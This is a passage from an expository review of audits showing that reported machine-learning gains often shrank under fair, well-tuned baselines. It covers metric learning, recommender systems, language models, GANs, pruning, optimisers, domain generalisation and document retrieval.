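Many papers had reported relative gains of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss. In the rerun, the contrastive loss had the highest Recall@1 on CUB200. On the other two datasets, the best newer losses beat it by three to four points. The 95% confidence intervals extended less than half a point either way, so chance is very unlikely to explain these gains. On Cars196, the best loss improved on the starting network by 39 points, but the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006, already improved on it by 35.

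These figures measure only progress in loss functions. Image search improved over the period partly because the networks improved. The ten-point difference between GoogLeNet and BN-Inception is larger than any gain over the contrastive loss in the table.

Equal conditions can also be unfair to some methods. All the losses shared one learning rate for the network and a batch size of 32, much as the LoRA variants shared a learning rate. Most results hardly changed when Musgrave and colleagues repeated the CUB200 experiment with a batch size of 256. But FastAP improved enough to match the other losses, so its low scores in the table are weak evidence against it.

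The rerun also casts doubt on the theories that came with the new losses. Musgrave and colleagues point out that if a paper explains a gain that doesn't exist, the explanation must be wrong too. For example, the triplet loss was supposed to improve on the contrastive loss by dropping the fixed thresholds, but it scored lower on all three datasets. Removing the thresholds did not help here, though they may still be a real restriction and the underlying mathematics may be sound.

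### Why untrained networks scored 81

Researchers also reported normalised mutual information, or NMI. To compute it, a program sorts the embeddings into clusters, usually as many as there are classes, and measures how much information an image's cluster gives about its class. A perfect match scores 100. Musgrave and colleagues found that untrained networks with random weights scored between 18.5 and 23.6 on CUB200, but between 73.1 and 81.2 on Stanford Online Products.

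A rough calculation shows why. The test half of Stanford Online Products has 60,502 images in 11,316 classes, or about five images per class. Suppose we sort the images at random into 11,316 clusters of about five. Knowing an image's cluster still narrows its class from 11,316 possibilities to about five. Identifying an image's class takes log₂(11,316) ≈ 13.5 bits, and once we know its cluster, only log₂(5.3) ≈ 2.4 bits are missing. The random clusters therefore supply about 11 of the 13.5 bits, for a score of about 82. A CUB200 cluster holds about 59 images, so a random one reveals much less about an image's class.

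An NMI of 88 on Stanford Online Products, reported without this random control, could easily have made a model seem nearly perfect. This kind of check also matters in interpretability. Musgrave and colleagues recommended a different score, MAP@R, which needs no clustering. If a class has R other images, MAP@R is calculated from the R nearest neighbours, and a correct neighbour counts for more when it ranks higher. If R is 10 and only the nearest neighbour is correct, Recall@1 is 100% and MAP@R is 10%.

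### Two other audits

A third group, Roth, Milbich and colleagues, ran its own audit at about the same time. *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning* (2020) compared 14 losses using ResNet50, averaging five runs of each, and also found that the methods performed much more alike than the literature suggested. Fehérvári and colleagues, who tested 12 methods, found that several older ones scored much higher than originally published. On Cars196, for example, a 2016 method called lifted structure rose from 49.2% to 65.3%, though part of the gain came from a better network. An ensemble method from 2018 fell from 84.2% to 75.9% with a smaller embedding.

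The three audits differ on which losses are best. Fehérvári and colleagues concluded that the triplet loss was the worst method they tested and no longer worth using as a baseline. But in the audit by Roth and colleagues, a triplet loss scored 62.9% on CUB200, just below the top score of 63.1%. It also beat the contrastive loss on all three datasets, the reverse of what Musgrave and colleagues found.

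Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers chose triplets. Most possible triplets are too easy for the network to learn from. Roth and colleagues scored 70.6% on Cars196 when they chose triplets at random and 79.1% with distance-weighted sampling, a 2017 technique that draws examples from the whole range of distances. That 8.5-point gain is larger than most differences between losses, so at least one idea from the period was a substantial improvement.

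The audits also differ in how they tuned the losses. Fehérvári and colleagues used a grid search, and Roth and colleagues tried a few values around those in the original papers. Musgrave and colleagues searched more thoroughly, and thought this was an important reason why the differences between losses shrank. The audits' results give that explanation only limited support. With embeddings of 128 numbers, the best and worst losses in Musgrave and colleagues' experiments were 5.4 points apart on CUB200 and 9.6 on Cars196. The corresponding gaps in the audit by Roth and colleagues were 4.6 and 11.1, although that audit used a different set of losses and a different network.

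### What later researchers adopted

Some papers soon added results under the new protocol, often as a supplement to the old one. *Deep Relational Metric Learning* (2021) kept the old procedure for its main results, conceded that the lack of a validation set left its conclusions open to question, and added experiments under the new protocol. *Mean Field Theory in Deep Metric Learning* (2023) reports results under both a "traditional" protocol and a "modern" one, which uses the full search with 50 rounds and four-fold cross-validation. *Generalized Sum Pooling for Metric Learning* (2023) also includes both kinds of result, and its "conventional" evaluation still uses the test set to decide when to stop training.

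DeMoor and Prevost (2024), in *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning*, wrote that most researchers in the field were still tuning on the test set. Of the seven recent rival losses they compared at the standard image size, only two had results from tuning on a validation set.

DeMoor and Prevost tuned their own loss with and without a validation set, which gives an idea of how much skipping one raises scores. On CUB200, the loss scored 71.8% with a validation set and 72.6% without one. The best of the five rivals tuned without a validation set had scored 71.9%, so the tuning method determined whether the new loss was just behind or clearly ahead. Fregonara and colleagues also found in their tuning experiment that the inflation was small but often enough to put a method ahead of a rival.

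DeMoor and Prevost also tested several losses under a version of the 2020 protocol. On CUB200 their new loss scored 69.6%, compared with 66.3% for the contrastive loss and 67.2% for the best of the others. On Cars196 it scored 89.5%, slightly below the 90.1% for CosFace, a loss from 2018. Progress after 2019 therefore looks much like progress before it, with gains of a few points on some datasets and none on others.

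Practice is still mixed in 2026. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) set aside 30% of the training data for validation, tuned the rival losses as well as its own, and used the test set only for the final measurement. It also used a recent network. *CouCE* (2026) still used BN-Inception and ResNet-50 on the three old datasets.

Those datasets may no longer separate good losses from bad ones. Musgrave returned to the question in a study of tens of thousands of training runs, *All You Need to Know About Training Image Retrieval Models* (Berton, Musgrave and Masone, 2025). On CUB200 and Cars196, the results were noisy and the choice of loss made little difference. Even assigning random labels to 32% of the training images hardly affected accuracy. DINOv2, a modern network, did about as well on CUB200 without metric learning as with it. The choice of loss mattered more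 on larger datasets, where the 2006 approach of comparing images directly overtook classification losses once batches reached about 256 to 512 images. The 2020 rerun used batches of 32, which may have favoured ArcFace and CosFace and could explain some of their remaining lead on Stanford Online Products.

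## Did neural recommender systems beat older methods?

Online shops and streaming services use recommender systems to choose what to show each customer. From about 2015, researchers published many neural networks for this purpose and reported that they were more accurate than older methods. When other researchers retested the networks, most were no better than well-tuned methods that were simpler and often much older. The problem has been well known since 2019, but audits of papers published between 2020 and 2024 found it again.

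### The task and the older methods

In top-n recommendation, the data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, and a 1 marks a purchase, a view or some other sign of interest. The program ranks the items a user has not yet chosen and recommends the top n, such as ten. To test it, researchers hide some of each user's choices and check whether the program recommends them. If they hide one item per user, the hit rate at 10 is the percentage of users whose hidden item appears in the top ten. If they hide several, recall at 10 is the share of those items that appear in the top ten. NDCG, another common score, gives more credit for a hidden item near the top of the list.

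The simplest method recommends the most popular items to everyone. Nearest-neighbour methods recommend items similar to the ones a user already chose, or items that similar users chose. Two items are similar if many of the same people chose both:

s = c / (√a × √b + h)

Here a and b are the numbers of users who chose each item, c is the number who chose both, and h is a setting called the shrink term. Suppose two popular films have 100 viewers each, 50 of whom watched both, and two obscure films have the same two viewers. If h is 0, the popular films have a similarity of 0.5 and the obscure ones have a similarity of 1, based on only two people. If h is 20, the similarities are 0.42 and 0.09. So even a method this simple needs tuning. A variant called RP3β models a random walk from a user to one of their items, then to another user who chose it, then to one of that user's other items. It ranks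 items by the chance that the walk ends there, with a correction for popularity.

Linear models learn a weight for each pair of items and score an item by adding up the weights that connect it to the user's earlier choices. SLIM (2011) and EASE (2019) are examples, and EASE has only one hyperparameter. Matrix factorisation gives each user and each item a list of numbers, much like the embeddings in metric learning. It predicts a user's interest in an item by taking the dot product of their lists, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Neural collaborative filtering, an influential method from 2017, replaced the dot product with a neural network that could learn more complicated relationships.

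### Two audits of the neural methods

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched four conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed neural methods for top-n recommendation. They reproduced seven. For six of them, simple nearest-neighbour or graph methods often performed better. The other, Mult-VAE, clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat the linear method SLIM.

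*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) extended this work. The researchers searched six conferences, found 26 relevant papers and could reproduce the experimental setup of 12. Simple, long-known methods outperformed 8 of the 12 neural methods. When the researchers added established linear and factorisation models to the comparison, the older methods outperformed 11. The exception was again Mult-VAE, which was clearly better on only one dataset.

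The recommender audits tested each method with the datasets, metrics and core code from its original paper, and with the original division into training and test data where available. Musgrave and colleagues, by contrast, had put all their metric learning losses through one common test. The audits' design suits checking a paper's claim, but it cannot rank the neural methods against each other. If the code was missing or did not run, the researchers wrote to all the paper's authors and waited 30 days. In the extended study, they got no reply about 10 of the 14 papers they could not reproduce. They tuned each baseline with 50 combinations of settings, up from 35 in the first study, and trained about 41,000 models in all.

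The table gives the first audit's results for neural collaborative filtering, as an example of what "outperformed" can mean. It shows the hit rate at 10, in per cent, for data from the image-sharing site Pinterest and for MovieLens 1M, a collection of a million film ratings.

| Method | Pinterest | MovieLens 1M |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 27.44 | 45.31 |
| Nearest neighbours (items) | 87.44 | 65.96 |
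| RP3β | 87.40 | 67.15 |
| SLIM | | 71.61 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 87.19 | 71.20 |

On Pinterest, the neural method performed about as well as the simple ones. On MovieLens, it beat them by at least four points, but SLIM did slightly better. So "no better" is a fairer description of the neural method than "worse". Even a tie counts against it, though, because it took four hours to train on MovieLens and SLIM took four minutes.

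Other gaps were much larger. CDL (2015) and CVAE (2017) recommend academic papers based on both the papers' content and users' choices. On one dataset, CDL's top 50 recommendations included 5.8% of the hidden papers and CVAE's about 8%. A nearest-neighbour method that compared only the papers' content found 19.9%. CVAE did improve on CDL, as reported, but CDL was a weak baseline. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues saw this pattern several times, with each new network tested mainly against the last one. The networks did win by a wide margin on a version of the data with only one known choice per user.

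The audits also found plain errors. In 7 of the 12 papers, the developers had used the test data to decide how long to train or which point in training to report results from. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tested SpectralCF, a graph-based method from 2018, on the train-test split of MovieLens that its developers supplied, its recall was about 50% higher than the best baseline's. But popular items were far more common in that test set than they would be in a random split. On new random splits, SpectralCF's recall at 20 was 18.4%, compared with 29.1% for RP3β and 18.5% for recommending the most popular items.

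### Did the neural methods get a fair chance?

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned the baselines afresh but ran almost all the neural methods with their published settings. This could be seen as unfair to the neural methods, just as the original comparisons had been unfair to the baselines. They argued that the published settings were appropriate because they came from the same datasets and test procedures. They also used validation data to choose the length of training again for every neural method. They retuned SpectralCF completely after replacing its test data, and it still lost.

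This is a good answer to whether the papers supported their claims, but a weaker one to whether the neural methods could have won. In *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress*, Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) acknowledge that developers who compared their methods only with weak baselines probably did not tune those methods thoroughly either, since they had no need to. They argue that anyone who proposes a method must show that it beats strong baselines, and that retuning every computationally demanding network would make audits impractical for most researchers.

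In a few cases, retuning has substantially improved a neural recommender's results. In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) ran a 2020 network called DGCF with the settings its developers had supplied. On data from Gowalla, a location-sharing service, its recall at 20 was 13.3%, well below the published 17.9%. Another group tuned DGCF systematically and reached 17.3%. That four-point gain supports the critics, but RP3β still scored higher, at 18.3%.

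The audits' way of counting defeats also slightly favours the older methods. A neural method loses if any of several baselines scores higher, and when scores are close, the best of several will sometimes be ahead by luck. Luck could explain a narrow defeat like the one on Pinterest, but it cannot explain the results for DCCF and BIGCF, two networks from 2023 and 2024 that Shehzad and colleagues also tested. Every baseline they ran, except recommending the most popular items, beat both networks on all three datasets.

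### How nearly every new method can win

Researchers in this field have unusual freedom in choosing how to compare methods. The 12 papers in the extended audit used 18 datasets and scored recommendation lists of 1 to 300 items, and most gave no reason for their choices. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues calculate that if a new method is no better than the old one, a researcher who tests it on ten metrics at the usual 5% threshold has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one significant gain. The calculation treats the metrics as independent. Real accuracy scores tend to rise and fall together, so the true figure for metrics alone is probably lower, but choosing among datasets and baselines as well would raise it.

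Even in a careful comparison, which method wins can depend on which standard metric is used. On film ratings from Netflix, the neural method Mult-VAE had a recall at 50 of 41.4%, compared with 40.0% for SLIM, an older linear method. On NDCG at 20, SLIM was slightly ahead, with 0.2473 against 0.2448.

Leaving out one baseline can also hide an important result. A 2018 paper reported that its network, CMN, beat all the methods it was compared with on data from the review site Epinions. The comparison did not include the simple baseline of recommending the most popular items to every user. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues added that baseline, its hit rate at 10 was 66.4%, compared with 49.5% for CMN.

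Tuning gives researchers the most freedom. *Everyone's a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models* (Shehzad and Jannach, 2023) tested seven neural methods on three datasets, first with arbitrary settings from the usual ranges and then with tuned ones. On each dataset, the worst tuned method beat the best untuned one, with an NDCG of 0.100 against 0.071 on MovieLens. A researcher could therefore present any of the seven as an advance over the other six by tuning only that one. On MovieLens, two of the tuned methods did worse than recommending the most popular items, which scored 0.162.

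The experiment shows that the danger exists but not how common it is, because arbitrary settings may be worse than those researchers typically copy from earlier papers. Shehzad and Jannach also point out that EASE would have ranked first on all three datasets, even against the tuned networks. This is some evidence that lack of tuning was not the only reason the neural methods lost in the audits, although the search for their best settings was fairly limited.

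Many researchers give all methods embeddings of the same length, often 64 numbers, "for fair comparison". This can have the same effect as no tuning, because the best length differs between methods, just as LoRA variants need different learning rates. In 2022, Steffen Rendle and colleagues found that iALS, a factorisation method from 2008, could compete with much newer models when its embeddings had thousands of numbers, as Benigni and colleagues recount.

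A shared dataset does not solve the problem by itself. In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019), Rendle, Li Zhang and Yehuda Koren studied rating prediction, the task of predicting how many stars a user will give a film. Over five years, many papers had used the same benchmark, MovieLens 10M, and reported results for the same baselines. Those results understated how well the baselines could perform. With a careful setup, ordinary matrix factorisation beat both its own published scores and those of every newer method.

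Rendle and colleagues contrasted this with the Netflix Prize, a public contest held from 2006 to 2009, where many people worked hard to get good results from simple methods. They concluded that a comparison is trustworthy only on a standard benchmark where the research community has tuned the baselines extensively. Unlike most researchers writing papers, contest entrants gain from improving a simple method if it helps them win.

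### The same fault after 2019

Most later researchers did not adopt the audits' main recommendation, to tune every method and describe how. Shehzad and Jannach examined 21 papers from five leading conferences in 2022, and only two fully documented the tuning of both the new method and the baselines. Six gave no information about the baselines' settings. The two researchers admit to similar gaps in their own earlier papers. Poor documentation does not prove poor tuning, but later audits reran the experiments and found weak baselines again.

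Shehzad and colleagues looked at networks that try to infer a user's intent, such as comparing products or just browsing. They found 13 recent papers in leading outlets and could run the code for five, almost the same proportion as in the first 2019 audit. Each of the five did worse than at least one older method. The BIGCF paper had mostly repeated the baseline scores from the earlier DCCF paper, which had set the embedding size to 32 for every baseline. Metric learning papers had also copied weak baseline scores from earlier papers.

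The networks in the next audit use diffusion, a technique behind many image generators, in which a model learns to remove noise step by step. DiffRec (2023) adds noise to the record of a user's choices and learns to restore the record, and the items it fills in become recommendations. Benigni and colleagues tested DiffRec and three later diffusion methods, all from the SIGIR conferences of 2023 and 2024, against 18 tuned baselines. For each of the four, at least one baseline did as well or better.

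The auditors repeated DiffRec's training ten times on Amazon book ratings and got an average recall at 10 of 6.9%, almost exactly the published figure. The best variant of DiffRec reached about 8.4%, while a nearest-neighbour method reached 11.3%. The DiffRec result was therefore reproducible in the narrow sense, and only the claim of progress failed. The original paper's only non-neural baseline was MF-BPR, a factorisation method from 2009. It scored 4.4% on this dataset even after tuning, less than any other personalised method in the audit's main comparison.

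Unstable runs were again a problem with the diffusion methods. GiffCF's accuracy, for example, varied by up to 18% between runs, and none of the original papers reported any variation. The researchers suspect that diffusion does not suit the task, because its strength is producing many plausible outputs, while the usual tests reward one nearly fixed list. In the published version of the study, Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema (2026) extended it to nine methods. They could fully reproduce only 25% of the reported results, and well-tuned simpler methods again consistently exceeded the published scores.

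These audits are better evidence about the field than a collection of suspicious cases, because the researchers selected papers by fixed rules. For the diffusion audit, they took the relevant papers from one conference session and added the 2023 paper that all of them cited. However, a small group of researchers wrote most of the audits, chose which topics to examine, and could test only papers with working code. Other groups have had mixed results. Benigni and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which MF-BPR, properly implemented and tuned, matched much newer methods, and another in which some graph networks beat traditional methods on some datasets. Companies also report using neural recommenders successfully, and they may have more data and more information about each item than the public benchmarks provide. Accuracy on hidden choices also may not show whether people like the recommendations.

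The main recommender conference, RecSys, opened a track for reproducibility papers in 2020. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, counted two papers in the first year and 22 in 2025. Most of the growth came from papers on datasets, software and broader benchmarks, while the number that repeated an earlier experiment stayed fairly stable. Even in this track, 29 of the 50 papers they analysed did not state how the researchers had divided the data. For 2026, the organisers narrowed the track to reproductions and shared resources. Researchers also keep building common test frameworks, such as *Eval4DiRec* (2026) for diffusion methods, but as of 2025 most published work in the field used none of them.

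This doesn't give researchers proposing a new method more reason to include a strong baseline. A reviewer who sees a dozen recent neural networks in a table may not ask for a nearest-neighbour method from the 1990s, and tuning a dozen networks takes a long time. KGIN, one of the intent-based networks, took about 33 hours to train once on a shopping dataset, while the nearest-neighbour method that beat it took less than three minutes. Trying 50 combinations of settings for KGIN would take more than two months on the same machine.

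## Where else did weak baselines inflate progress, and where was progress real?

Audits of language models, image generators, pruning, domain generalisation, training optimisers and document retrieval found that reported gains depended partly on weak or badly matched comparisons, as in metric learning and recommender systems. How much progress remained after fairer comparisons varies a lot between areas. In document retrieval, a new kind of network brought large gains within a year of a very critical audit.

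### Old methods that caught up

A language model predicts the next word of a text. In 2017 the usual network for this was the LSTM, a 1997 design that processes one word at a time and keeps a running memory. Two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and NAS, a network that a program had found by searching through thousands of candidates, had better published scores. The usual score is perplexity, and lower is better. A perplexity of 60 means that predicting the next word is about as hard for the model as choosing among 60 equally likely words. On the Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of text, the highway network had scored 65.4 and a NAS network of similar size 64.0, compared with 69.0 for a slightly larger LSTM.

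Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared an LSTM, NAS and a highway network with the same number of weights. An automatic tuner chose the settings, which took about 1,500 trials for one LSTM. With 24 million weights, the LSTM scored 58.3, NAS 59.7 and the highway network 62.2 (lower is better). Retraining with other seeds suggested that a gap of one point was reliable. The LSTM also won on a second dataset and tied with the highway network on a third.

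All three designs beat their published scores on the Penn Treebank, but the LSTM gained most. Melis and colleagues think this is because the highway network's inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly than anyone had tuned the LSTM, though they could not rule out that their own setup favoured the LSTM. Their experiments also show that much of the real progress came from two techniques, each of which mattered more than the choice among the three designs. One is a recent technique that uses the same word embeddings for reading words and for predicting them. Without it, the LSTM's perplexity rose from 58.3 to 63.2. The other is variational dropout, which switches off the same random units throughout a passage to reduce overfitting. Without it, perplexity rose to 64.5.

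Domain generalisation has a similar history. The aim is to do well on a kind of data missing from training, for example to recognise objects in sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons. The obvious baseline is to pool all the training images and train as usual. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared this baseline with eight specialised algorithms on seven datasets. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and each held-out domain, and repeated the study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, while the best specialised algorithm averaged 67.2% and the worst 65.5%.

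Ordinary training also beat the best published result on four datasets, with 85.7% accuracy against 84.5% on the dataset that includes sketches and cartoons. This is weaker evidence, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network and more varied image processing than most earlier papers. They acknowledged that their result "does not refute prior work", since some competing methods might improve by as much with the same changes.

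Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), one of the specialised algorithms, may have a real advantage that is hard to use. It is designed to find patterns that hold in every training domain, and its inventors tested it on handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings with data from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% on these digits and ordinary training scored 52.0%. When they chose the settings with data from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training scored 58.5%. IRM can therefore do what its inventors intended, at least on this dataset, but only with settings that a user has no legitimate way to find. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm is incomplete until its developers say how to choose its settings.

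They released their code as a testbed called DomainBed, and other researchers soon used it. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) compares a new method with 18 others under DomainBed's rules. The method's developers noticed that the released code and seeds did not reproduce DomainBed's published results, because the random search drew different settings.

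### Gains that shrank

An optimiser is the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its weights. AdamW has been the standard choice for language models for years, and developers of newer optimisers have typically claimed that theirs reach the same result 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) traced many of these claims to a poor baseline. Several papers had run AdamW with the learning rate from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Changing that one number made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, a speedup as large as most of those claimed for the newer optimisers.

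Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They measured speed by how much training text each optimiser needed to reach the same error. If AdamW needs 14 billion words and another optimiser needs 10 billion, the speedup is 1.4. No optimiser did better than 1.4, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best reached only about 1.1. At that size, the alternatives showed no visible benefit on practical tests. After the longest training runs, AdamW averaged 67.2% across ten benchmarks, and Muon, one of the fastest alternatives, averaged 67.0%.

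One of the older papers is a check on this explanation. The paper that introduced the Soap optimiser tuned its AdamW baseline separately and claimed a speedup of only 1.4 times. That was the closest of all the published claims to what the audit found.

The small gain that remained still mattered. The 2025 audit predicted from the shrinking speedups that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at seven billion parameters. Yet the developers of Kimi K2, a very large model, had already trained it with a variant of Muon, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 as another adopter. Adoption is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but these developers pay for the computing, so they have good reason to care whether an optimiser works.

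Wen, Dang and colleagues then introduced Hyperball, a method that keeps more of the gain, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026). Optimisers usually stop weights from growing by shrinking them slightly at every step. Hyperball instead rescales each weight matrix to its original size after every step, so training changes only the matrix's direction. With Hyperball, Muon was 20 to 30% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon. It also beat AdamW at eight billion parameters, although the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand. Muon's advantage may therefore have declined with model size because of how it controlled its weights, not because of a limit of the approach.

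The result also depends on which resource a comparison keeps equal. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 comparisons with equal data, but AdamW did better on language models when training time was equal. The standard Muon code spent more than half the training time on the optimiser's own calculations. The 2025 audit had measured training by the amount of text instead of by time, because a good implementation can cut this overhead to less than 10%.

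Weak baselines are still a problem in this area. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) reports that properly tuning the baseline removed about 90% of a proposed Muon refinement's advantage on small models. The remaining share grew from about 10% to 21% of the original advantage as the models became eight times larger, the opposite of the trend in the 2025 audit.

The evidence on generative adversarial networks, or GANs, is harder to interpret. A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. After the first GAN in 2014, researchers proposed many new loss functions. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, tested seven versions on four datasets, using the same network for all but one. They tried 100 random combinations of settings for each version and dataset, then retrained the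 best one 50 times. They scored the images with FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

| Version | Digits | Clothing | Small photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating GAN (2014) | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN (2017) | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN-GP (2017) | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence that any version consistently beat the non-saturating GAN, one of the two versions in the original 2014 paper. This fits the results for WGAN-GP, which was far better on faces and far worse on digits. It fits the results for WGAN less well, because WGAN tied on digits and had a better average on the other three datasets. But good settings for WGAN carried over less reliably from one dataset to another, and with a small tuning budget the researchers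 could not tell which version was better. A worse method could beat a better one if it was tuned more.

They also warned that differences might grow with larger networks and more detailed images, which they had not tested. *StudioGAN* (2022) put 30 GANs in one software library, including larger designs such as BigGAN and StyleGAN2, and still identified common practices that made comparisons unfair.

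### A literature that nobody could rank

Pruning removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller or faster. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 81 papers to find out which pruning methods work best, and concluded that nobody could tell. More than a quarter of the papers made no comparison with an earlier pruning method, and another quarter made only one. The papers used 195 combinations of dataset and network, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 papers. Researchers also disagreed about how many calculations an unpruned network performs. For AlexNet, a well-known network, three papers reported 371 million, 724 million and 1.5 billion calculations per image.

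The researchers then pruned more than 800 networks themselves and found that ordinary choices could change which pruning method looked better. Removing the smallest weights in the whole network gave higher accuracy for a given number of remaining weights, but removing the same share from every layer gave higher accuracy for a given number of calculations. Most papers report only one of these measures, or use them on few examples. The weaker method could also appear to lose less accuracy when the two methods started from differently trained copies of the same network.

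Blalock and colleagues still concluded that pruning works. Many groups had shown that it can shrink a network substantially with little or no loss of accuracy, and that sensible methods beat removing weights at random, at least when removing many. But switching to a better network design usually helped more. They also found that a popular 2015 paper had reintroduced a method from 1989, so some of the apparent novelty came from forgetting older work. Their recommendations and shared software did not quickly settle the matter, judging by the title of a 2023 paper, *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*

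### The reversal in document retrieval

In document retrieval, a program ranks a fixed collection of documents by relevance to a user's query. Researchers compare methods on shared collections from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations. In *Improvements that don't add up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) gathered results published on these collections between 1998 and 2008. Many papers had reported significant improvements, but the scores had not risen overall.

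This can happen even if every paper reports its experiment correctly. Two researchers may each add a different idea to the same basic system and get a higher score. If both ideas use the same information, using both is hardly better than using one. For example, adding synonyms to a query and adding words from the best-matching documents both help find texts that use different words from the query. A gain over a weak baseline may therefore disappear when the same idea is added to a strong one.

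Lin (2018), in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, complained that papers on neural ranking had the same fault. He picked two papers from the previous two months and compared their results on Robust04, a 2004 collection of news articles, with those of RM3. This older technique runs a keyword search, adds characteristic words from the top documents to the query, and searches again. The usual score on Robust04 is average precision, which is 1 if every relevant document is ranked above every irrelevant one. The best network in the first paper scored 0.2971, and a carefully tuned RM3 scored 0.2973. The best network in the second paper scored 0.272, and RM3 scored about 0.30.

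Lin noted that two examples could not show how common the problem was, so for *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019), he and several colleagues collected scores from 109 papers that had used Robust04 since 2005. In 36 papers, the baseline was worse than the median entry in the original 2004 evaluation. In 65, even the best result was worse than RM3 with its default settings. Only six papers beat the best entry from 2004, and the highest score dated from 2009. Some of the papers aimed at speed or theory rather than better rankings, so these counts overstate the problem a little.

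Yang and colleagues also tested whether neural gains would add to a strong baseline. They combined the scores of each of five networks with those of a tuned RM3:

score = α × (neural score) + (1 − α) × (RM3 score)

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen on validation data. Only one network, DRMM, gave a significant improvement, from 0.303 to 0.315 in the main test. The researchers suggested that the other four, which try to match meanings more than words, might need more training data than the collection's 249 queries provided.

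That explanation soon looked right. BERT, from 2018, is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It learns about language from a huge body of general text before anyone trains it to rank documents, so it depends much less on a small set of judged queries. Yang and colleagues mention an early BERT-based ranking system by MacAvaney and colleagues, which had an NDCG score of 0.538 on Robust04, compared with 0.451 for tuned RM3 and 0.472 for RM3 with DRMM. Its gain over tuned RM3 was about four times DRMM's, though the experiments may have divided the queries differently.

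A year after his first essay, Lin took it back in *The neural hype, justified!* (2019), which describes the original as a rant and celebrates the progress made since. But according to *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey, most of the older networks had failed to beat a well-tuned keyword search when training data was limited, and a separate group confirmed this with more networks and different code. Lin and his colleagues had been right that many published gains were illusory, but neural ranking was not hopeless, and their own result for DRMM was already evidence of that.

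### Where the scores held up

Progress on ImageNet, a widely used benchmark, held up on new test images. By 2019, researchers had been measuring image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images for years, so later networks might have done better partly because their designers had fitted them to those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which the researchers thought was probably because the new images were slightly harder. But the ranking of the networks stayed largely the same, and gains on the old images carried over to the new ones. If the progress had come from fitting the old test set, the newest networks should have lost most of their lead.

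Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined more than a hundred contests on the website Kaggle. Entrants see their scores on one set of data throughout a contest and can keep adjusting their models, but scores on separate data decide the winner. They compared the two sets of scores and found little sign of substantial overfitting. This fits the small inflation that Fregonara and colleagues measured in their tuning experiment.

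These two studies are good evidence against one fault, the repeated use of a test set, but they can't rule out weak baselines. A badly tuned LSTM tested on fresh text would still have lost to the highway network, so the ranking would have looked stable. Weak baselines are less of a problem in contests such as the Netflix Prize.

### Why the audits give no failure rate

The table sets these audits beside those of metric learning and recommender systems.

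| Area | Claim | Result of the audit | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Newer designs beat the LSTM | The LSTM won on two datasets and tied on one | Transformers replaced all three designs |
| GANs | New losses beat the 2014 original | No version won clearly everywhere, but some gains were large | Researchers built shared software and larger networks |
| Pruning | Each new method improves on earlier ones | Pruning works, but the papers do not allow a ranking | Comparisons were still confusing in 2023 |
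| Domain generalisation | Specialised algorithms beat ordinary training | No algorithm gained more than one point on average | Other researchers adopted the testbed |
| Optimisers | Training is 1.4 to 2 times as fast | At most 1.4 times, and 1.1 on the largest models | Developers of large models adopted Muon |
| Document retrieval | Neural ranking beats keyword search | One of five networks improved a tuned baseline | BERT brought large gains |
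| Metric learning | New losses greatly raised accuracy | Gains of a few points at most | Small, uneven gains continued |
| Recommender systems | Neural methods beat older ones | Older methods beat 11 of 12 | Later audits found the same fault |

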